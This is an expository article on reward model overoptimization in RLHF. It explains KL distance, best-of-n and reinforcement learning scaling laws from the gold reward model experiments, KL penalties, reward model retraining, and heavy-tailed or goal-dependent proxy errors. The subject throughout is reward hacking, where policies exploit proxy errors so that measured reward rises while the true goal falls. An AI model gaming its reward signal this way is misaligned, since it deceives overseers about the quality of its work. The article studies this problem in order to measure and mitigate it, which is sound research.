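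Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern for a different reason. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that the reward rose approximately linearly with $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ during training. They explained this by treating training as a small change to the starting policy, so that the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change while the KL distance grows with its square. For example, moving a policy from 50% good answers to 55% gives a KL distance of 0.005 nats, while moving it from 50% to 60% doubles the gain and quadruples the distance to 0.020 nats.

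The Anthropic researchers also guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on the reward. Mroueh's result supports a limit of that shape, though not the slope of their line. Gao and colleagues used $d$ as the horizontal axis of their formulas because KL distance behaves like a squared distance. On this axis, ordinary diminishing returns look roughly like a straight line, which makes bends with other causes easier to see.

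### One pool of answers for every n

Best-of-n doesn't require measuring the KL distance, but it does require measuring the goal at each n. The obvious way for n = 1,000 is to draw 1,000 answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score, score it on the goal, and repeat the procedure many times. Each repetition produces only one goal score, and measuring n = 500 this way requires drawing new answers.

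The researchers behind *WebGPT* (2021) described a much cheaper estimator in an appendix. They drew one pool of $N$ answers to each question, scored every answer on both measures, and sorted the pool from lowest to highest proxy score. Instead of drawing new groups of n answers, one can then consider every possible group of n within the pool. The answer at rank $i$ is the best of its group in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible groups. If $G_i$ is its score on the goal, the estimate is

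$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G_i.$$

For example, a pool of four answers might have goal scores of 1, 3, 2 and 0, ordered from highest to lowest proxy score. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The first answer has the higher proxy score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the estimate is $(3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 2)/6 = 1.83$. The estimate is 1.5 for both n = 1 and n = 3, and 1 for n = 4. The four proxy scores and four goal scores are therefore enough for a complete, though very noisy, curve that rises and then falls.

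A pool of 1,000 answers per question is enough to estimate the best-of-n result for every n from 1 to 1,000. Running best-of-n once separately for each n would take 500,500 answers per question. The pooled estimates are also unbiased, because every group of n answers in the pool is a fair sample. But estimates for different n are not independent, and when n equals the pool size $N$, the estimate depends on a single answer per question. It therefore helps to average over many questions and to make the pool larger than the largest n of interest.

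In WebGPT, the goal score came from a second reward model trained on separate data. This second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected its scores to become too high at larger n, because strong enough selection would exploit its errors too.

### Ten nats of reinforcement learning

Best-of-n soon becomes impractical, because each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Hilton and Gao wrote in their April 2022 post that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. Hilton and Gao hoped that better reward models and training methods would allow optimization to go far beyond that.

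10 nats is a round figure. The two final policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Best-of-n would need about 3 million and 180 million samples, respectively, to move that far.

### Limits of the unit

Two policies at the same KL distance have not necessarily gone through the same amount of optimization, which Hilton and Gao summarize as "not all nats are equal." In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, policies from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning had similar quality when their average reward was the same, but the reinforcement learning policies had a larger KL distance.

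A policy can move far from its starting point without changing its reward. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with the word "Certainly", and a trained policy always does. That change alone puts the trained policy 6.9 nats from the start, more than best-of-1,000, even if the word has no effect on the reward. Kwa and colleagues found a more extreme case when they searched for token sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the start, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

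A policy's average score can also change a great deal within a very small KL distance. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of 1,000 because of an error in the reward model. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time is less than 0.1 nats from the starting policy, but its average score is about 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, the average can rise without limit while the KL distance shrinks toward zero. The square-root limit does not apply in that case. They did not find this possible failure in practice, since the two reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) conclude that best-of-n should search widely for the best answer when the tails are light and more cautiously when they are heavy.

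A large KL distance is not necessarily a sign of trouble either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers watch for it because it can reveal a bug or a broken model. But *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason through problems step by step, dropped the KL penalty. Such training can take a model far from its starting point anyway, and the reward came from checking final answers against correct ones, not from a reward model.

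Gao and colleagues found that KL distance gave clean trends as long as the optimization method stayed the same. They advised against using it to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL distance than best-of-n.

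## The gold reward model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure performance on the goal at many KL distances and for many proxy reward models.

### The gold model and the proxies

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt, so one ranking could supply up to 36 pairwise comparisons. They chose this size to save compute and because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. In a separate test, they split labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. These models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of labelers in the fifth group 69.6%. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted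 a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would have.

The experiment doesn't depend on this accuracy, since the gold score is the goal by definition. It had four steps:

1. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on InstructGPT's human demonstrations, which gave them starting policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used the smaller one.
2. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held out 10% for testing.
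3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons, or on fewer when they studied the effect of data. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, with best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score as the KL distance grew.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the pooled estimator from WebGPT for best-of-n, and used n to calculate the KL distance. For PPO, it set the KL penalty to zero except in the experiments about the penalty itself. It mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

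The labels in step 2 are not random, so an answer that is even slightly better always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.5 points would win only 62% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random with these probabilities, but the results were noisier. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, random drawing changed 33.6% of the labels.

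The paper includes an example of best-of-n selection on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
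| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, because enlarging the pool cannot lower its maximum. The gold score fluctuates, and its curve becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole slightly above the correct answer, the sponge.

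### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward models have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each one to give the starting policy an average score of 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. They later decided the rescaling was unnecessary but kept it.

When the better answer always wins, a proxy can keep lowering its loss by exaggerating the difference between the scores. The researchers therefore also multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities came as close as possible to the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. For example, if one answer's gold score was 0.5 points higher, the target probability for that answer was 62% instead of 100%.

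The researchers made all these adjustments after the experiments. The adjustments can't affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. The researchers thought the adjustments probably wouldn't have affected reinforcement learning either, because Adam, the algorithm that updated the policy's parameters, is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

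### Two formulas

With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gao and colleagues found these forms by fitting different candidates to their curves, not by deriving them from a theory. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can also change with proxy size and the amount of data.

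Dividing by $d$ gives the average gain per unit of $d$, which shows what the coefficients mean. For best-of-n, this average is $\alpha - \beta d$, so it starts at $\alpha$ and drops by $\beta$ with each unit of $d$. For reinforcement learning, it is $\alpha - \beta \log d$, which equals $\alpha$ at a KL distance of 1 nat and drops by about $0.69\beta$ every time $d$ doubles. The curve for reinforcement learning therefore bends much more gently at large distances.

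To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are illustrative values and not from the paper. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL distance of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The score returns to zero at twice that $d$, or four times the KL distance, which is 25 nats. Best-of-n could not reach that point in practice because it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

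For reinforcement learning, the same step gives

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

Putting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ into this formula would place the peak at about 3,000 nats, with a gold score of 11 standard deviations, so the coefficients of one method cannot be applied directly to the other. A more reasonable illustration for reinforcement learning is $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which gives a peak score of 1.34 at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. The score returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, or at about 150 nats.

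| KL distance in nats | d | Gold score, best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Gold score, reinforcement learning (α = 0.75, β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| 36 | 6 | −1.20 | 1.27 |

Both curves are flat near the top. In the reinforcement learning example, stopping anywhere between 9 and 36 nats gives at least about 94% of the best possible gain, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact position of the peak.

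### An error in a caption

The paper includes a chart of the maximum best-of-n gold score that the formula implies for each reward model. The caption gives this maximum as $\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the 2023 conference version repeats it. But by the derivation above, $\alpha/(2\beta)$ is the value of $d$ at the peak, and the maximum score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. In the example, the caption's expression gives 2.5, while the true maximum is 1.25.

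The units also show that $\alpha/(2\beta)$ can't be a score, since doubling every gold score would double both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and leave their ratio unchanged. The two expressions agree only if $\alpha = 2$, which is unlikely. If gold scores are roughly normal with a variance of 1, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2}\,d$, or about $1.41d$, so $\alpha$ should not exceed 1.41. In that case, the caption's expression overstates the maximum by at least 41%. The mistake may be confined to the caption, since the expression appears nowhere else in the paper.

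### How well the formulas extrapolate

The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it held for data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still described the gold scores well.

Increasing n sixty-fold, from 1,000 to 60,000, increases $d$ by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, but the test could still have failed. In the illustrative best-of-n example, the gold score is 0.80 at $d = 1$ and 1.25 at n = 1,000. A curve of the reinforcement learning type that passes through both points rises to 1.36 at n = 60,000, while the best-of-n formula falls to 1.16. This difference would be easy to see after averaging over many prompts.

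The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, then fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to only the smaller KL distances and checked the result against the larger ones. This check tests the coefficients but not the choice of formula, especially since they had rejected another formula partly because it extrapolated badly.

That rejected formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log(1 + d))$. The researchers considered it because the formula they kept can't be right near the starting point. The kept formula's slope, or gain per unit of $d$, is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. Adding 1 inside the logarithm fixes the slope, but it made predictions for larger distances substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have introduced a third coefficient.

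They also tried $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which has a finite slope but again a third coefficient, $\gamma$. The best fits had a small $\gamma$. For small $\gamma$, $d^{\gamma}$ is close to $1 + \gamma \log d$, so the formula is nearly the same as the logarithmic one. With $\gamma = 1$ it is exactly the best-of-n formula. The two laws can therefore be seen as members of one family, in which the loss term grows faster with $d$ for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

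The problem near the starting point has little effect on a single training run. In the reinforcement learning example, the formula exceeds the limit of $1.41d$ only below $d = 0.11$, or about 0.01 nats. The problem matters more when the formula is applied to many short runs, as Gao and colleagues did for repeated retraining.

The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the scores look almost linear in $d$, but they curve slightly, and a straight line fitted them badly. The gold formulas with a much smaller $\beta$ fitted better, but for both methods they predicted proxy scores that were too low at large distances. The scores eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, as Anthropic's researchers had found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The lack of a good formula limits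 the practical use of the laws, because a developer normally sees only the proxy score and cannot use the 2022 results to calculate the gold score from it.

### Larger reward models

To study the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, so only $\beta$ changed. In both cases $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, and larger proxies generally led to better gold scores. The researchers interpret the falling $\beta$ as a smooth improvement in robustness, which they connect to extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy.

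A logarithmic trend means each tenfold increase in size lowers $\beta$ by about the same amount. If $\alpha$ is constant, equal reductions in $\beta$ have a growing effect on the peak. For example, with $\alpha$ at 0.75, lowering $\beta$ from 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from 10 nats to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.10 to 1.34. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to 55 nats and raises the score to 1.85.

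The position of the peak is also much harder to predict than its height, because a small error in $\beta$ can shift the predicted position by tens of nats. The trend can't continue forever, since $\beta$ would eventually reach zero and the gold reward would never decline.

### More data

More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Repeating data was no substitute for collecting more. A proxy trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one trained for a single pass. A proxy trained for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better, with the same number of training steps as the four-pass proxy. Losses on held-out comparisons followed the same pattern, at 0.686 for one pass over the small data set, 0.684 for four passes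 and 0.655 for the larger set, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

The researchers also suspected that only this held-out loss matters. If so, a small proxy trained on plenty of data and a large proxy trained on less would be equally robust whenever their losses were equal. They compared the losses with the gold scores at n = 1,000 across many combinations of size and data, and considered the result weak evidence for the hypothesis.

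Aouad and colleagues later measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. Each proxy's highest gold score at any n rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this line explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic rules can't be distinguished for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the larger ones.

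Their explanation starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If the data reveal nothing about any other answer, the best a policy can do is choose the best one it has information about. The possible gain therefore grows with the number of answers as slowly as it does in best-of-n. With $p$ as the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the gold scores, they prove that

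$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL distance. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow in step with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other answer's quality. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from one answer to similar ones, so the rule's close fit is somewhat surprising. The limit also only levels off as $K$ grows, so it explains why a given amount of data can support only so much optimization, but not why the gold score falls after the peak.

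### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies when optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, as expected. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although the researchers had thought a more capable policy might find and exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

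The researchers suggest that a larger policy may be better at modeling the human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can be viewed as adjusting this starting distribution according to the reward, and a better starting distribution would not necessarily put more pressure on the proxy. The finding supports only tentative conclusions, because the two policies differ in size by a factor of five, while the proxies differ by a factor of 1,000.

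### The KL penalty

In this experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several penalties. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but its gold score there was not measurably different from that of an unpenalized policy passing through the same KL distance.

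Proxy scores, by contrast, were higher for penalized policies than for unpenalized ones at the same KL distance. The penalty had therefore led to different answers, which the proxy scored higher but the gold model did not. A reader of the researchers' summary post found this surprising and argued that it can't hold for very good proxies, because if a proxy is almost identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score must mean a higher gold score. In reply, Gao and colleagues guessed that the cause was the number of training steps. A penalized policy needs many more steps to reach the same distance, and the extra steps might let it exploit the proxy further.

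The researchers trusted this result less than their others because some other PPO settings did not produce it, although they saw the same pattern in other environments. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions. This limit, like an explicit penalty, slows the growth of the KL distance, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization, and the researchers did not know why.

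Sources disagree about whether the penalty helps. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) take the 2022 result as a sign that the penalty may not improve performance. They note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where fixed rules determine the reward, but warn that dropping it is riskier with a learned reward model. They instead penalize the size of the gradient, which steers training away from policies where a small change would sharply change the reward. This outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments.

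### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline afterward. According to Gao and colleagues, this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each PPO step modifies the policy from the previous step, so the changes accumulate. Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

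Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike in a plot of the gold score against the proxy score than in one against the KL distance. At first, reinforcement learning needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher. Its larger KL distance therefore doesn't mean that it damages the goal more.

Both methods maximize the proxy score, which is a reason to use it as the horizontal axis. But the score depends on the particular reward model, and the researchers had no good formula for how it grows.

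### Retraining the reward model

In practice, developers can collect new human labels during training and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of equal length, with a new proxy for each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes

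$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right),$$

and the total after $k$ rounds is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, covering the 20 nats in four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.34 to 3.21. The benefit comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so retraining does not reduce losses that show up as a lower $\alpha$.

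The formula also implies that the peak moves to $k$ times its original $d$ and becomes $k$ times as high. This follows from the assumption that each round starts with an equally good new proxy, so every round can reach its own peak. The prediction is too optimistic for large $k$. Beyond about 41 rounds in the example, the predicted gain at 20 nats would exceed $1.41d$, the limit even for a perfect proxy. By that point each round covers a distance of only 0.11, where the formula's slope is too steep. The same calculation with the best-of-n formula gives $d(\alpha - \beta d/k)$, which never rises above $\alpha d$, so the unlimited benefit comes from the logarithm's behavior near zero. Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some unknown maximum number of rounds.

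Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of retraining with much smaller models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 or 160 million. Retraining greatly improved the gold score, which became negative beyond about 200 nats after the first round but stayed positive even at large distances after four. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

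The best results came from training each new proxy on all the labels collected so far and restarting the policy from its original state in every round. The formula assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped. When Wolf and colleagues let it continue, it could not recover from the overoptimization of earlier rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula also assumes short rounds, while each round in these experiments ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, which could take the policy well past its peak, so the result doesn't refute the formula. It suggests that retraining works only if developers stop each round in time, which requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

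## Whether the taxonomy explains the measured curves

Gao and colleagues proposed that the coefficients in their formulas correspond to kinds of failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. In their interpretation, α reflects regressional failure and β mostly reflects extremal failure. The argument has four premises:

- Random noise in the proxy absorbs part of the optimization, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. This lowers the slope.
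- Noise of this kind can never make the gold score fall.
- The gold score does fall, because optimization moves the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. This bends the curve downward.
- Causal failure would look like regressional failure, and the models were too weak for adversarial failure.

### Why noise alone cannot make the curve fall

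The formula for regressional failure extends to any means and variances. For a normally distributed gold score $X$ and independent normal noise $Z$, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold score. If the gold score and the noise both have mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 2.4, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold score, however strong the selection.

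Gao and colleagues proved this formula for normal noise and showed that it holds approximately for non-normal noise confined to a very narrow range. They concluded that the observed decline must come from noise that violates these assumptions or from another kind of failure.

The expected gold score keeps rising under weaker assumptions than the formula needs. It can never fall as the proxy score rises if the noise is independent of the gold score and has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and exponential noise all qualify, and the gold scores can have any distribution. With such noise, a further increase of a given size never becomes more probable as the noise gets larger. An answer with a low gold score needs more noise to reach a given proxy score than an answer with a high gold score does, so it is no more likely to reach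 an even higher proxy score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give examples at this limit and beyond it, using a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, which only just qualifies as log-concave, the goal rises and then levels off. With power-law noise, it eventually falls, and even a very accurate proxy supports little optimization. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14%, or about 2 nats, can be counterproductive.

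A decline therefore requires either an unusual noise distribution, most plausibly one with heavy tails, or errors that depend on the goal.

### What alpha measures

Because proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to $d$, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as a measure of regressional failure. But if the error is purely regressional, their rescaling of the proxies should already have removed this difference. In the example above, the best scaling factor is about 0.74, which lowers the answer's proxy score from 3 to about 2.2, slightly less than its expected gold score of 2.4. If a rescaled proxy still rises faster than the gold score, something other than regressional noise must be causing the difference.

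Noise would still lower α. If the gold scores of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n with a perfect proxy raises the gold score by about 1.3 per unit of $d$. The noisy proxy in the example correlates with the gold score at 0.89, so it raises the gold score by about 1.16 per unit. For best-of-n, α can therefore serve as a rough measure of how well the proxy and gold scores correlate.

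This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smallest of these proxies were surely noisier than the largest, since the researchers had excluded two even smaller ones for doing little better than chance.

The reinforcement learning α also depends on the unit of KL distance, because it is the average gain per unit of $d$ at 1 nat. If researchers counted KL distance in hundreds of nats, α would instead reflect the average gain at 100 nats. For a proxy whose α is now 0.75, that gain is 0.17 per unit of $d$ if β is 0.25, and −0.06 if β is 0.35. Proxies that now have the same α could therefore have different ones after the change, and some could be negative. Changing the unit can't alter how noisy a reward model is, so this α can't be a measure of noise. The best-of-n α doesn't have this problem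 because it is the slope at the starting point, whatever the unit.

### Whether causal failure would look the same

Gao and colleagues' example of causal failure is a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because length and quality have a common cause, such as how informative the answer is. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

This departs from Garrabrant's account, in which selecting among existing cases leaves such a correlation intact. If informative answers tend to be longer, the longest of 100 finished answers will still tend to be more informative. But a policy that learns to write longer answers can add length without adding information. On Garrabrant's account, causal failure should therefore appear in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n, so comparing the two could detect it.

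In that comparison, reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, which is what causal failure would produce. But it later reached a higher peak gold score, which causal failure doesn't explain. A common cause is also only one of the causal structures that can separate a proxy from its goal. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) distinguishes it from two others.

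A reader of the researchers' summary post doubted that the effects of different kinds of failure would separate so neatly into terms of a formula. Gao thought that at least the regressional failure that satisfies the shrinkage formula's assumptions could be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry."

### What beta measures

The best-of-n formula equals $\alpha d - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, since $d^2$ is the KL distance. The second term therefore subtracts the same amount, β, for each nat, starting with the first. This is surprising if β represents a failure that begins only once the answers leave the training distribution.

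In the best-of-n formula, the gain per unit of $d$ falls at a constant rate from the start. But in Garrabrant's circle example, it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 at 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, because the boundary has little effect yet. It then drops to 0.94 at 10,000 draws, 0.80 at 100,000 and 0.67 at a million.

The formula looks more like the type of extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call an insufficient model. If the proxy score is $U = kd$ for some constant $k$, the gold score is

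$$\frac{\alpha}{k}\,U - \frac{\beta}{k^2}\,U^2.$$

This has the same structure as their example $V = U - 0.01U^3$, with a square in place of the cube. The error is present at every score but is small enough to ignore at low scores.

The measurements can't rule out sharp boundaries because they average over many prompts. If the proxy fails suddenly on each prompt, but at different distances, the average will still bend gradually.

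For reinforcement learning, β can't be purely a measure of loss, because $\log d$ is negative below 1 nat and a larger β would raise the gold score there.

### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues examined the possibility that the noise has heavy tails, by which they mean that the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. They showed that, under this condition, the average score can grow without limit at almost no KL distance.

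Suppose the original policy gives answers with a proxy score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy that gives such answers with probability $10/t$ raises the average score by at least about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats when $t = 1{,}000$ and only about 0.0003 nats when $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats for any large $t$.

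If the goal's distribution has light tails, such a policy can't raise the goal's average much, because it is very close to the starting policy. A KL penalty therefore doesn't prevent the failure, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem requires that proxy scores have heavy tails and a finite mean under the starting policy, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

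The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL distance would both grow, in which case the goal might still improve. They also proved that if the goal and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit.

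To find out whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two public reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat had a distribution close to normal. A 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia also gave nearly normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. These samples can't reveal errors much rarer than one in tens of thousands, and they show the distribution of the score, not of the error. However, Kwa and colleagues think a heavy-tailed error is unlikely to leave the score light-tailed.

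Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones. The best-of-n measurements give some evidence against this. If the scores followed a power law, the highest of n scores would grow as a power of n, and therefore exponentially in nats. But Gao and colleagues measured proxy scores that grew slightly more slowly than $d$.

Independent heavy-tailed error also can't explain the negative gold scores that Wolf and colleagues found, because such error never lowers the average value of the goal below its starting point.

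### Error that depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline in the 2022 experiments probably came from dependence between the error and the goal. Answers with large errors may tend to have features that lower their gold-model scores.

Whether a proxy's errors do harm depends on which answers they favor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n still picks the best one.

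*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and answer C is rare. Best-of-n gives the following averages.

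| n | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few draws, A mostly replaces B. With more draws, C replaces A, and by n = 20 the result is worse than no optimization. The error is small and bounded, and C's score is only slightly higher than A's, so this decline requires neither heavy tails nor an extreme proxy score.

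The average goal can decline even when the error is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal with variance 1 and an error that averages zero at every value of the goal. The error has variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. As one selects for higher proxy scores, the average goal tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because among the answers with noisy scores, those with a goal value near 1 need the smallest error to pass a high threshold. The average goal first rises to about 0.74 at 1 nat, then drops to about 0.31 at 3.5 nats, and then slowly climbs toward 1.

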